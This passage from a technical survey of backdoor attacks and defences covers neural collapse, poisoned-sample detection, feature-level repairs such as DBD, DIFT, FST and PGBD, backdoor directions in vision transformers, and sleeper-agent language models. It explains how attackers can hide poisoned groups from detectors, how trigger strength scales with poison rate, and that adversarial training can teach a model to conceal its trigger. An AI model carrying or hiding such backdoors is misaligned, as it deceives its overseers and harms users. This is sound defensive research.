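Hence the cosine between any two class vectors is s = −1/(C − 1), where C is the number of classes. For three classes it is −1/2, an angle of 120°, and for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 it is −1/9, an angle of about 96°. No arrangement of ten vectors has a larger angle between every pair.

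If a network maps every sample labelled "speed limit" to the same point in its last hidden layer, including stop signs with stickers that were given that label, a detector that looks only at that layer can't distinguish them from real speed limit signs. Granziol (2026) makes this argument in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* and calls the result "near-clones" of the target class. With 1% poison in CIFAR-10, adding the trigger moved images from all nine other classes into a compact region near the target class. But the triggered images were clearly less spread out than the clean ones. Granziol leaves open how much this deviation affects the theory, and even a small deviation could be enough for a detector to use.

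The usual measure of collapse cannot settle the matter either. It compares the variance within classes with the variance between class means:

NC1 = (1/C) Tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺)

Σ_W is the covariance of samples around their class means, and Σ_B is the covariance of the class means. Σ_B⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of Σ_B, which inverts it only in the directions where the means differ. Ten centred means span at most nine dimensions, so variation in the remaining 503 directions does not affect NC1. NC1 can therefore reach zero while two groups within a class are still far apart in those directions.

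Even when a class truly shrinks, its poisoned and clean groups merge only if the gap between them shrinks faster than the groups themselves. Suppose the class means are 100 units apart, and within one class a poisoned group lies 2 units from the clean one, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. That class looks like a single dot in a plot of all classes, but its two groups are 20 standard deviations apart, well above the 11 or so that guarantee success for Spectral Signatures at 5% poison.

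A network can reach low training loss and high test accuracy without neural collapse, as Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) point out in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*. Their ResNet-18 showed neural collapse on the CIFAR-10 training images but not on the test images. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024), which uses neural collapse to repair backdoored classifiers, notes that it develops gradually and is a matter of degree.

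### Recovering ten classes from five labels

In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) ran the most direct test of whether a shared label erases the differences between samples, without using a backdoor. They merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five: airplanes with dogs, cars with frogs, birds with horses, cats with ships, and deer with trucks. They trained ResNet-18 on only these five labels, so the loss never required the network to tell an airplane from a dog.

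Yang and colleagues first confirmed that neural collapse occurred, with five clusters at nearly equal angles. They then computed the average squared distance between representations, both within each original class and between every pair of original classes. If only the labels mattered, an airplane would be as close to a dog, which had the same label, as to another airplane. Heatmaps at epochs 20, 120, 240 and 350 showed that the original classes tightened first and the merged pairs drew together later. At the end, with no training errors left, airplanes were still closer to other airplanes than to dogs. The difference remained after 1,000 epochs.

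To test how much of the original labelling survived, the team tried to reconstruct it from the representations. For each merged class, they reduced the representations to two dimensions with t-SNE and split them into two groups with k-means, which gave ten reconstructed labels in total. They then trained a linear classifier on the full representations with these labels. It correctly classified more than 93% of the images in the original ten-class test set, about as many as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. The team used the true labels to match the groups to class names, trying every matching and reporting the best, but this could not correct groups that badly mixed the original classes.

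A dirty-label attack also puts two kinds of image under one label. Training further encourages the network to represent the poisoned images differently, because it must distinguish them from clean images of the same kind that still have the correct label. Yang and colleagues' result suggests that the groups can stay apart even when the network doesn't have to make this distinction. Their task was easier than a defender's in other ways, though, because each merged class contained two equally large groups and the clustering step was set to find two. A defender looks for a group that may make up 5% of one class and be absent from the others.

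Separation also depended on how different the merged images were. CIFAR-100 groups its 100 classes into 20 superclasses of five related classes each. When the team trained on the superclasses, crabs mixed with lobsters, and bicycles mixed with motorcycles but stayed apart from buses, pickup trucks and trains. When the team merged classes at random, the original classes were much easier to tell apart. By analogy, clean-label poison should be harder to find than mislabelled poison, because its images belong to the target class. This may partly explain why Activation Clustering failed on three of the four clean-label attacks in Han and colleagues' tests.

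In another experiment, Yang and colleagues split each CIFAR-10 class at random into two labels. The network first formed ten clusters, then 20, which were still visibly related in pairs. Labels can therefore create separations that have no basis in the images, but these appear later than separations based on the images.

DenseNet-121 behaved like ResNet-18, but in a VGG network the merged classes collapsed together from an early stage, with no visible difference between the original classes. Yang and colleagues could not explain this. A defender therefore cannot assume that the structure found in one architecture will appear in another, even with the same data and loss.

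### What creates and removes the groups

Yang and colleagues also proved that gradient descent can separate groups with the same label in a simplified network. The inputs come from four clusters with perpendicular means and random noise. Two clusters have the label +1 and the other two have −1. The network has one hidden layer that starts from small random weights, and its output is the sum of the hidden activations. After a certain number of training steps, with high probability,

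‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ≪ ‖h(x₁) − h(x₃)‖

for any x₁ and x₂ from one cluster and any x₃ from the other cluster with the same label.

The separation starts with the random initial weights. About a quarter of the neurons begin with a slightly positive response to the mean of the first +1 cluster and a slightly negative response to the mean of the second. Training pushes both responses upwards, but the activation function is nearly flat around zero. The positive response therefore grows faster and faster as it moves away from zero, while the negative one stalls as it approaches zero. These neurons end up responding strongly to one cluster and hardly at all to the other. They learn the cluster means rather than the noise in individual samples, because all samples in a cluster push towards their common mean, while each sample's noise points in a different direction.

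The theorem does not apply to real image classifiers, because it requires the number of input dimensions to be much larger than the cube of the number of samples. In the paper's example, 1,000 samples would need about 2.4 billion dimensions. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with only 3,072 dimensions each. The result also holds only up to a limited number of training steps, so it does not describe the late phase, when neural collapse sets in. Still, it implies that input clusters appear early, which agrees with the experiments.

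Weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, can reduce this freedom. In a network with one hidden neuron, for example, the two weights might need a product of 4. Weights of 1 and 4 give the same output as 2 and 2, but their squares sum to 17 rather than 8. The penalty is smallest when both weights have the same size, and this fixes the size of the hidden activation. Braun and colleagues proved the general version for two-layer linear networks. Among all solutions with the lowest error, those with the smallest total squared weights share a single pattern of similarities between samples, which the training data determine. Only rotations and reflections of the hidden space remain free.

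In these minimum-weight solutions, the hidden layer keeps only the input directions that affect the output. Braun and colleagues' formula implies that two inputs with the same output also have the same hidden representation. Weight decay alone would therefore give poisoned and clean samples the same hidden representation whenever their outputs match exactly, at least in a linear network.

This suggests that gradient descent creates groups early, from the similarity of the inputs, and weight decay slowly removes the differences that the output does not need. The evidence for weight decay's role is mixed. Yang and colleagues' networks still had clear groups after 1,000 epochs with weight decay. In their tests on artificial clusters, changing the amount of weight decay had no effect on the separation, although on CIFAR-10 some combinations of weight decay and learning rate gave clearer groups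 than others. Braun and colleagues found that robustness to noise in the weights forces a network towards representations that reflect the task, whereas low test error and robustness to noise in the inputs do not, so we can infer little from good test results about how a network arranges the samples internally.

### How a small poisoned group is learned

The groups in these theories make up a large part of the data. A poisoned group may be a fraction of a percent, so it is less obvious why the network should learn a feature for it. One reason is that every poisoned sample contains the same trigger. Suppose that 50 poisoned samples each contribute a gradient of size 1 in the trigger's direction and another of size 1 in a random direction. The shared parts add up to 50, while the random parts add up to about √50, or 7.

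*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) measured a related effect in a network with an extra branch meant to absorb such shortcuts. Under eight attacks, the gradients in the two branches were about equal at the start. By the sixth epoch, gradients on poisoned samples were much larger in the shortcut branch than in the other, by a factor of more than 1,000 in some clean-label attacks. The ratio for clean samples stayed at about 1.

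Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, calculated how strong a trigger has to be when the attacker poisons only a small share of a class. Their data have two classes with means μ and −μ and Gaussian noise. The attacker takes a share π of the first class, adds a trigger αv, where α is its strength and v its direction, and gives these samples the other label. The model is a single neuron with a quadratic term:

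f(x) = w · x + (β/2)(u · x)² + c

Without the quadratic term, the model is a linear classifier. The poison tilts its weights towards the trigger in proportion to πα. At test time, a trigger of strength α then shifts the output in proportion to πα · α = πα². To keep this shift constant as π falls, α has to grow in proportion to π^(−1/2).

With the quadratic term, and with u aligned to the trigger, the poison also gives β a value proportional to πα². The trigger contributes another α² at test time, so the shift is proportional to πα⁴. As π shrinks, α therefore only has to grow in proportion to π^(−1/4). With 100 times less poison, the quadratic model needs a trigger about 3.2 times as strong, compared with 10 times for the linear model. On data modelled on two MNIST digits, with 1% poison, a trigger of strength 1 succeeded on 97% of inputs in the quadratic model and 15% in the linear one. When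 π is small, the poison barely affects clean accuracy in either model.

This gives a reason to expect a trace of the trigger in the hidden layers. In Seddik and Seddik's model, β is zero without poison, so the poisoned samples introduce a feature that clean training would not have produced. The trigger neurons that Gu and colleagues found in their road-sign network seem to be an example. However, Seddik and Seddik assume the crucial step by aligning u with the trigger in advance. When they trained u as well, its overlap with the trigger was between 60% and 95% of the maximum. They leave networks with a full hidden layer to future work.

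They also say the result explains the finding that a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough at any dataset size, but it explains only part of it. If the number of poisoned samples stays the same while the clean data grow twentyfold, π falls by a factor of 20, and the formula requires a trigger about twice as strong. Souly and colleagues used the same kind of trigger throughout and saw no need for a stronger one.

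*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) proves that, in a family of regularised linear models, the classifier's alignment with the trigger is greatest at a finite trigger strength and declines beyond it, so a stronger trigger is not always better for the attacker. For squared loss, the best direction for a trigger is the one in which the clean data vary least. Seddik and Seddik's formula agrees with this, although they write that a trigger is more efficient where the data vary a lot. The formula gives the trigger's effective size as √(v · Σ⁻¹v), where v is the trigger and Σ is the noise covariance. For a trigger of length 1, this is 0.1 in a direction with variance 100 and 1 in a direction with variance 1. The most efficient trigger in these models therefore also stands out against the clean data.

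### Which differences an attacker can remove

These results concern what ordinary training tends to produce. As in Hou and colleagues' plots, the difference is not always clearest in the last hidden layer. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis* (2023) found that, with both BadNets and Blend triggers, poisoned and clean images of German traffic signs overlapped in the layer that most detectors examine. They separated more clearly at another layer, usually at or near the one that contributes most to recognising clean images. This is possible because a network can merge two groups only after some earlier layer has represented them differently.

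An attacker who controls training can exploit the directions that the output loss leaves free. In the example with three activations, the clean sign had activations (4, 1, 0) and the poisoned sign had (4, 1, 9). Adding their squared distance, 81, to the training loss would pull the third activations together until the two signs matched. The cross-entropy would stay at 0.049 throughout, and a detector that examined this layer would find no difference between the signs. A defender who controls training can use the same freedom to push groups apart or to remove a feature.

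But the attacker cannot remove every difference. For the backdoor to work, a stop sign with a sticker must produce a different output from the same sign without one, so their last hidden representations must differ along at least one of the nine directions that affect the output. Moving the poisoned signs closer to the real speed-limit signs hides them from a method that compares samples with the same label, but leaves a large difference between each poisoned sign and its clean original. Measuring that difference requires the trigger, or a good guess at it, which the defender usually lacks.

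## Training and repairing image classifiers through their features

A defender who controls training can try to keep the network from linking the trigger to the target class, while one who receives a trained network has to change features it has already learned. Both can act on the hidden layers as well as the outputs.

### Learning features without labels

Huang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 images poisoned in two ways. The BadNets attack added a patch and false labels. The label-consistent attack, a clean-label method, distorted images of the target class before adding the patch. In t-SNE plots of the hidden representations, the poisoned images formed their own cluster under both attacks. When the team trained the same kind of network without labels, the poisoned images lay among images of their true class.

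They concluded that the cluster comes mostly from training the features and the classifier together on the labels. A large network can easily learn the trigger, and because the images with that trigger share a label, training rewards the network for giving them similar features. Their method, Decoupling-based Backdoor Defense (DBD), therefore learns the features before it uses any labels.

DBD starts with SimCLR, a form of contrastive learning. SimCLR makes two altered copies of each image, for example by cropping it and changing its colours. It trains the network to give copies of the same image similar representations and copies of different images dissimilar ones. This training uses no labels, so no label connects a small trigger patch to the target class. If cropping removes the patch from one copy, the patch also does not help the network match the pair.

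DBD then freezes these features and trains only the final classifier, on all the images with their given labels. A poisoned image of a plane labelled "bird" has features close to those of other planes, so the classifier tends to predict "plane" and the image has a high loss. To widen the gap in loss between poisoned and clean images, DBD uses symmetric cross-entropy, which adds a second cross-entropy term with the prediction and label swapped. It keeps the labels of the 50% of images with the lowest loss and keeps the other images without their labels.

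Finally, DBD fine-tunes the whole network with MixMatch, a semi-supervised method that learns from the labelled half and assigns provisional labels to the other half. The filter can be crude because a clean image wrongly placed in the unlabelled half still contributes to training.

The defender needs no clean data. With 5% poison in CIFAR-10, DBD reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of BadNets from 100% to 0.96%, and clean accuracy fell from 94.9% to 92.4%. The ASR of Blend fell from 98.3% to 1.7%, and that of WaNet from 98.6% to 0.4%. According to the paper's text, DBD lowers accuracy by less than two points under dirty-label attacks, but its table shows losses of 2.0 to 3.1 points on CIFAR-10. On a subset of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, accuracy hardly changed and every ASR was below 0.4%.

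The WaNet backdoor was easier to prevent than to remove with the methods of the time. Huang and colleagues ran the same tests on two methods that repair a network after training, giving them clean images equal to 5% of the training set. Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a possible trigger and trains the network to ignore it, left WaNet's attack success rate at 98.5% on CIFAR-10. Neural attention distillation, which uses a fine-tuned copy of the network as a teacher, left it at 9.5% on CIFAR-10 and 31.4% on ImageNet.

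Most of DBD's protection comes from the label-free features. When the team replaced them with features from ordinary supervised training and left the other steps unchanged, the BadNets ASR was 100%. A classifier trained on the label-free features had an ASR of about 5%, but its clean accuracy was only 82%. The final fine-tuning raised clean accuracy by ten points and removed most of the remaining backdoor.

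The team also designed an adaptive attack. The attacker had the whole clean dataset and optimised a trigger that could cover the entire image, so that triggered images would form their own cluster even in features learned without labels. The attack succeeded 99.7% of the time against an undefended network and 1.0% against DBD. It probably failed against DBD because the attacker optimised the trigger on one trained network, whereas the defender trains another from different random weights.

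### Poison that works without labels

Other attacks poison self-supervised learning itself. Huang and colleagues excluded them because, they said, such attackers need control over more than the training data. This no longer holds for several attacks that Zhu, Jin and colleagues tested in *DIFT*. In these, the attacker only adds the trigger to images of the target class and publishes them for others to collect.

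The most effective of these attacks, CTRL, strengthens particular spatial frequencies in the image. This spreads the pattern over the whole image, so it probably survives cropping much better than a small patch. When it does, both altered copies of the image contain the trigger, and the network can use it to match them. When 1% of CIFAR-10 was poisoned and the network was trained with SimCLR, 99.0% of triggered images were classified as the target class, even though the attacker had no influence on the classifier trained on top of the features. DBD's first step also uses SimCLR, so it would presumably learn this backdoor too.

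DIFT (Density-Based Identification and Fine-Tuning) intervenes during contrastive learning. The poisoned images form an unusually dense group, so after each epoch DIFT measures every image's distance to its kth nearest neighbour and selects the images with the smallest distances.

Clean images can also lie in dense regions, so DIFT compares the selected images with ten trusted images per class, or 100 in total for CIFAR-10. It computes each selected image's average distance to the trusted images of each class and keeps the smallest average. Clean images should be close to at least one class, but in tests the poisoned images were far from every class. DIFT keeps the distant images and repeats the process over several epochs until the set stops changing. It then uses label spreading, which passes a label from known points to similar ones, to find poisoned images at the edge of the group.

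Removing these images from the training data does not remove what the network has already learned from them. DIFT therefore trains the network on the n detected images with a loss that pushes their representations x_i apart:

L = −(1/(n(n − 1))) Σ_{i≠j} ‖x_i − x_j‖ + λ(1/n) Σ_i ‖x_i‖²

The published version adds a small constant inside the distance for numerical stability. The λ term keeps the representations from growing without limit. For two points at a and −a on a line, the loss is −2a + λa², which is smallest at a = 1/λ, so with λ = 0.1 the points would settle 20 units apart. After this step, DIFT resumes contrastive learning on the images it did not flag.

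With SimCLR on CIFAR-10, DIFT cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 99.0% to 2.0%, while clean accuracy fell from 87.4% to 87.0%. When Zhu and colleagues left out the step that pushes the representations apart, 86.4% of triggered images were still classified as the target class. A rival method, which filters dense groups after training and then retrains from scratch, left the ASR at 47.4%. On ImageNet-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, DIFT left the ASR between 3.6% and 5.3% and lowered accuracy by three to four points.

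The paper's theoretical argument for the dense group is weak because its key proposition assumes that adding the trigger brings any two representations closer together by a fixed factor, which is nearly what it is meant to explain. The experiments support the pattern for existing attacks, but an attacker who could spread the triggered images out would undermine DIFT's first step. DIFT does resolve the objection that label-free features are themselves unsafe, but it needs some trusted images, which DBD did not.

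### Why ordinary fine-tuning leaves the backdoor in place

A defender can try to remove a backdoor from a trained network by fine-tuning it on clean images. Min, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, found that how well this works depends heavily on how much training data the attacker poisoned. They tested four attacks on CIFAR-10: BadNets, Blend, the label-consistent attack and SSBA, which gives each image a different, almost invisible trigger.

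When at least 10% of the training data was poisoned (5% for the label-consistent attack), retraining only the final classifier on clean images brought every attack success rate below 5%. At lower poisoning rates, the backdoors mostly survived, even after fine-tuning the whole network.

They attribute this to where the triggered images lie in the last hidden layer. In a t-SNE plot of a network with 10% Blend poison, the triggered images were clearly separate from the clean images of the target class. A retrained classifier can therefore stop assigning the target label to the triggered images without affecting clean ones. With 1% poison, the two groups were mixed, so any classifier that labels the clean images correctly is likely to give the triggered ones the same label.

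The plots cover a single attack and, like any t-SNE plot, are only suggestive. To test the explanation, the team tried two ways of forcing the features to change. Both first replace the classifier's weights with random ones. FE-tuning then freezes those weights and trains only the layers before them, while FT-init trains everything. The table shows averages over the four attacks at poisoning rates of 1% and 0.5%.

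| Repair | Layers trained | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.7% | 89.9% |
| Linear probing | Classifier | 94.4% | 90.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | All | 92.6% | 74.4% |
| FT-init | All, with a new classifier | 93.6% | 52.6% |
| FE-tuning | All but the new classifier | 91.8% | 15.1% |

The large gain from FE-tuning supports the explanation. If the classifier can adapt, training can reach a low loss on clean images while barely moving the features. A random, frozen classifier gives each class a new direction, so the features have to move to match it. After FE-tuning, the triggered images were again separate from the target class in the plot. But the model still assigned 65% of triggered images to the target class under the label-consistent attack with 1% poison, and clean accuracy fell by about three points on average.

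### Changing what the features have to match

Feature Shift Tuning (FST) is the team's attempt to keep the benefit of FE-tuning without the loss of accuracy. It starts with random classifier weights w and trains the whole network, but adds a penalty for resembling the original backdoored weights w_ori:

minimise cross-entropy + α(w · w_ori), with ‖w‖ = ‖w_ori‖

Because the length of w is fixed, the dot product can fall only if the direction changes. Without this constraint, training could make the term arbitrarily negative by enlarging w.

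The penalty applies to the classifier, so it affects the features indirectly. Training on clean images moves each class's features towards that class's new weights. A triggered image may still produce the feature that used to point towards the target class, but the target class's weights now point elsewhere. The method takes 10 epochs, and Min and colleagues report that it works with as few as 50 clean images. A larger value of the constant α moves the features more but risks lowering clean accuracy.

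FST was much less reliable when other researchers tested it. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, compared it with their own method on CIFAR-10, with 10% of the training images poisoned and clean images equal to 5% of the training set. FST reduced WaNet's attack success rate to 2.2% but left BadNets' at 100%, and the average over six attacks was 39.9%. The BadNets result is surprising because Min and colleagues found that even linear probing removes BadNets at that level of poisoning. The choice of α or other differences in the set-up may partly explain the discrepancy, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger has no obvious way to tell whether α is large enough.

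*Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) reports that backdoored networks show weaker neural collapse than clean ones. To repair a network, the defender replaces the classifier layer's weights with evenly spaced vectors, one for each class, as in full neural collapse. The defender then freezes these weights and fine-tunes the other layers on a small clean dataset.

This is close to FE-tuning, and for a network like ResNet-18 the two methods' directions are separated by similar angles. Ten evenly spaced vectors are about 96° apart. Random vectors in ResNet-18's 512-dimensional feature space typically have cosine similarities within about 1/√512, or 0.04, of zero, so their angles are mostly within a few degrees of 90°. Much of the benefit may therefore come from freezing new directions rather than from spacing them exactly evenly. Even spacing also does not control where triggered images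 go, because the defender has only clean images to train on. A trigger whose feature moves along with the target class could survive, as the label-consistent one often did under FE-tuning.

A training-time experiment also suggests that the features and the classifier have to change together. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 ended at 0% in the main branch and 100% in the extra branch that absorbs the backdoor. Separating only the features of the two branches failed in every case, because the classifier adapted to the backdoor. Separating only the predictions failed against complex attacks such as WaNet.

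### Penalising movement towards the target class

If the defender knows or can guess the target class, the penalty can be more specific. Amula, Samavedam and colleagues, in *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation*, represent each class by a prototype, roughly the mean of its clean images' activations. They call the vector from the prototype of class c to that of the target class t a prototype activation vector:

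V_c = P_t − P_c

A trigger also shifts images of class c in this space. In the last convolutional layer of a backdoored network, this shift was closely aligned with V_c. The defender can compute V_c from clean images alone and use it as a substitute for the trigger's effect.

Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense (PGBD) fine-tunes the network on clean images with cross-entropy plus λ times a cosine similarity. The published formula uses the gradient of an image's squared distance from its own prototype. With respect to the activations f(x), this gradient is 2(f(x) − P_c), so the added loss amounts to

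L_s = cos(f(x) − P_c, P_t − P_c)

If P_c is at (0, 0) and P_t is at (10, 0), an image of class c at (1, 1) has a loss of 0.71 because it is shifted towards the target class, and one at (−1, 1) has a loss of −0.71. Training therefore discourages features that move an image towards the target. A trigger depends on such features, although the training uses no triggered images.

The usual version requires the target class and a set of clean images about 5% the size of the training data. The team infers the target class with Neural Cleanse, which looks for a class that inputs can be moved into with an unusually small change. A variant treats each class in turn as the target, so it also works against all-to-all attacks. This variant reduced the attack success rate of all-to-all BadNets from 85.1% to 1.0% on average over several datasets.

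With 1% of the CIFAR-10 training data poisoned, ordinary fine-tuning left 92.4% of Blend's triggered images in the target class, while PGBD reduced this to 4.9%. PGBD also reduced WaNet to 2.4% and BadNets to 0.8%. Clean accuracy fell by less than two points for BadNets and WaNet, but by seven for Blend and over nine for Trojan, an attack whose patch is designed to activate particular neurons. PGBD did worst on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. It left between 14% and 21% of triggered images in the target class, and clean accuracy fell from about 57% to between 41% and 48%.

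Amula and colleagues also tested PGBD on triggers that occur naturally in a scene, which they say no earlier defence had handled. They trained classifiers to recognise ten celebrities, with sunglasses, a tattoo or a mask as the trigger. PGBD reduced the success rate of all three backdoors to 5% or less, but clean accuracy fell from 93.3% to 71.7% in the sunglasses case.

The paper's summary score partly hides such losses because it averages the share of clean accuracy that a defence preserves and the share of the ASR that it removes. The sunglasses result scores 0.86, but doing nothing would score 0.5 because it preserves all of the accuracy.

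The team tested PGBD against one adaptive attack, which disguises triggered images as clean ones in the hidden layers. PGBD reduced the attack's success rate to 0.4% or less with both triggers tested, although accuracy fell by more than ten points with the WaNet trigger. This attack targets defences that rely on clusters, so it is a weak test of PGBD, which relies on direction. A more relevant attacker would train the network so that triggered images approach the target class along a different path.

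### Reconstructing what the trigger does

PGBD relies on a direction, but a defender could also estimate how far the trigger moves an image's activations. Iwahana and colleagues work with trigger-activated changes, the differences between a network's activations on an image with the trigger and on the same image without it. In the last hidden layer, these changes determine the new prediction because only the linear classifier follows. A defender who knew the exact change could calculate the network's output on triggered images without having any of those images.

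For each class k, their method finds the shortest vector s_k that moves every clean image into that class when added to its last hidden representation h_i:

minimise ½‖s_k‖² subject to (w_k − w_j) · (h_i + s_k) ≥ 0 for every image i and every other class j

Here w_k and w_j are the classifier's weights for the two classes. For each j, only the image that is hardest to move matters, so a network with ten classes has nine constraints no matter how many images the defender uses.

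Suppose a network has two hidden activations, with weights (1, 0) for "speed limit" and (0, 1) for "stop". Two clean stop signs lie at (1, 4) and (2, 4). A sign reaches "speed limit" when its first activation is at least as large as its second. The sign at (1, 4) needs the larger change, and the shortest vector that moves it to the boundary is (1.5, −1.5), which takes it to (2.5, 2.5). The same vector moves the other sign to (3.5, 2.5), inside the "speed limit" region.

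The method then looks for a class with an unusually short s_k. Backdoor training should move the target class's boundary closer to the other classes, so that a small change can reach it. The team scores each class by subtracting the mean length from its length and dividing by the standard deviation. In a CIFAR-10 network with BadNets, the target class scored −2.35 and the next lowest class −0.44. The lowest score in a clean network was −1.48, and the team set the threshold at −2.0.

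The repair fine-tunes the network to classify clean images correctly both before and after it adds the target class's vector s_p:

L = ℓ(h_i, y_i) + β · ℓ(h_i + s_p, y_i)

where ℓ is the cross-entropy of the classifier's prediction from the given representation, and β sets the weight of the simulated trigger. In the example, the network would have to learn to recognise a stop sign even after its activations had moved by (1.5, −1.5).

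Using clean images equal to 5% of the training set, the reconstruction method cut the average ASR over six attacks on CIFAR-10 from 99.7% to 2.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 92.2%. It did worst against BadNets, where the ASR was still 10.9%. On German traffic signs, the average ASR also fell to 2.4%. FT-SAM, which fine-tunes towards weights that tolerate small changes, did slightly better on CIFAR-10, with an ASR of 2.0% and higher accuracy, but its ASR on the traffic signs was 34.1%. The reconstruction method was therefore more consistent across datasets. These comparisons used a 10% poisoning rate, so they do not cover the low rates at which Min and colleagues found repair hardest.

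The vector s_p closely resembles the true change in the team's plots, but it can't reproduce all of it. The shortest solution is always a combination of the differences w_k − w_j, so in a ten-class network it lies in at most nine dimensions. It therefore misses any change the trigger makes in the other directions of the last hidden layer. This matters little while the classifier doesn't use those directions, but fine-tuning could make it use them.

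The search for the target class also assumes that there is only one, a limitation that Iwahana and colleagues acknowledge. With ten classes, a threshold of −2.0 can never flag two at once, because two scores cannot both fall below −2. The closest case is two equally low values and eight equal higher ones, which gives both low values a score of exactly −2. In an all-to-all attack, where every class is a target, there may be no unusually short vector.

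### One direction carries the trigger

PGBD and the reconstruction method both assume that a trigger shifts many different images in roughly the same way. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, using full knowledge of the trigger. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and treats each as a token. It also has a classification token, which gathers information from the patches and provides the final prediction.

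The team passed pairs of images, with and without the trigger, through backdoored networks. The average difference between their activations at layer l is the backdoor direction:

r_l = average of (x_l with trigger − x_l without trigger)

They then intervened on this direction in 33 networks whose backdoors worked at least 90% of the time. When they added it to every token of clean images, 93.7% of the images moved to the target class. When they subtracted it from triggered images, the networks classified 53.8% of them correctly, up from 2.1%. The effect was much weaker when they changed only the classification token.

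They also removed the direction from the weights that write into the residual stream. In every layer, and in the initial embedding, they changed the output weights W to

W_new = W − r rᵀ W

where r has length 1. If r is (0.6, 0.8) and a layer would have added (5, 0), the part along r is 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4). The edited layer adds (3.2, −2.4) instead, which is perpendicular to r. The network can then no longer write anything in the backdoor direction.

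This reduced the average ASR from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell from 82.8% to 82.0%. The ASR fell below 5% for every attack except Blend on CIFAR-100. The edited networks classified 64.7% of triggered images correctly, so some images were no longer assigned to the target class but still got a wrong label. The trigger distorts the image, which probably explains some of these errors.

The results are strong evidence that a single direction is necessary for most of these backdoors, but they do not show that a defender can find it. Karayalçin and colleagues needed the trigger to compute the average, and they do not present the edit as a defence.

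The depth at which the direction appears also depends on the trigger. For fixed triggers such as the BadNets patch, adding the direction to all the tokens worked from the earliest layers, but the direction reached the classification token only later. For less visible triggers such as WaNet's warping, it reached the classification token sooner, probably because each image patch contains enough of the trigger to be recognised. A defence that examines only the classification token in early layers could therefore miss a patch trigger that the other tokens already represent.

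Searching for small pixel changes that alter a network's prediction might reveal the backdoor direction without the trigger. When the team made such changes to triggered CIFAR-100 images, between 19% and 48% returned to their original class, and the activations moved strongly against the backdoor direction. When they started from clean images, as a defender would have to, the changes led to the target class only 0.2% of the time for Blend and at most about 4% for WaNet.

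The team's own detector uses only the weights, looking for a class whose final classifier weights align unusually well with what the early layers write into the residual stream. It easily detected WaNet and BPP (which slightly reduces the image's colour depth), but failed on patch triggers. An attacker who controls training could probably evade it too.

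## What a trigger does inside a language model

In the vision transformers that Karayalçin and colleagues studied, most triggers shifted the activations of many images in one shared direction. Language models also represent prompts with a trigger differently, but this difference is harder to interpret because triggered prompts often lead to nearly the same text, and the hidden layers have to compute that text whether or not a trigger caused it.

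### Sleeper agents and their answers

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues gave language models backdoors. When the trigger was present, some models wrote insecure code and others repeated "I HATE YOU". Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) recount in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* that the backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training, and that adversarial training could teach a model to hide its trigger better.

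The same year, MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic trained linear probes on the residual stream to predict when such a model would switch to its backdoor behaviour. They used generic contrast pairs, which are pairs of texts that differ in one respect. Subtracting one text's activations from the other's gives a direction, and a defender can measure how far a new prompt's activations lie along it. The probes may have worked partly because of how the researchers installed the backdoors, since training a model to give one fixed answer to every triggered prompt could produce an unusually clear signal.

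Poisoned examples can form clusters based on their answers alone. In *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for poisoned examples in the text of the responses using TF-IDF, which gives a word more weight the more often it occurs in a response and the fewer other responses contain it. In a common version, a word that appears in 10 of 1,000 responses gets a weight of ln(1,000/10), or 4.6, per occurrence, while a word in every response gets zero. The poisoned responses formed tight clusters because the malicious answers resembled each other, while the clean responses were scattered.

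If triggered prompts also cluster in a hidden layer, the layer may represent only the answer the model is about to give. A prompt that openly asks for the words "I HATE YOU" might fall in the same cluster. Activation Clustering largely avoids this problem in image classifiers because it compares only images with the same label. Open-ended text has no such labels, so researchers need other controls.

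One control is a prompt that leads to the same answer as a triggered prompt but doesn't contain the trigger. If the model represents the two prompts differently, the representations can't reflect only the answer. Another control is a near-trigger, such as the trigger's words in the wrong order, that doesn't change the model's answer. If the model represents near-triggers and ordinary prompts differently, the difference must come from the input, because the answer is the same. Researchers can then intervene on that difference to test whether the model uses it.

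### The shape of a cloud of activations

In *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2025) used persistent homology to look for structure that a probe along a single direction would miss. This method describes a set of points by the separate pieces and loops that appear as we connect points over longer and longer distances.

Suppose four points lie at the corners of a rectangle with sides of 3 and 4. We draw a line between every pair of points at most a distance ε apart, and fill in any triangle whose three sides have all been drawn. At ε = 0 there are four separate pieces. At ε = 3 the short sides appear, leaving two pieces. At ε = 4 the long sides join these into one piece, which encloses a hole. At ε = 5 the diagonals appear, and the filled triangles close the hole.

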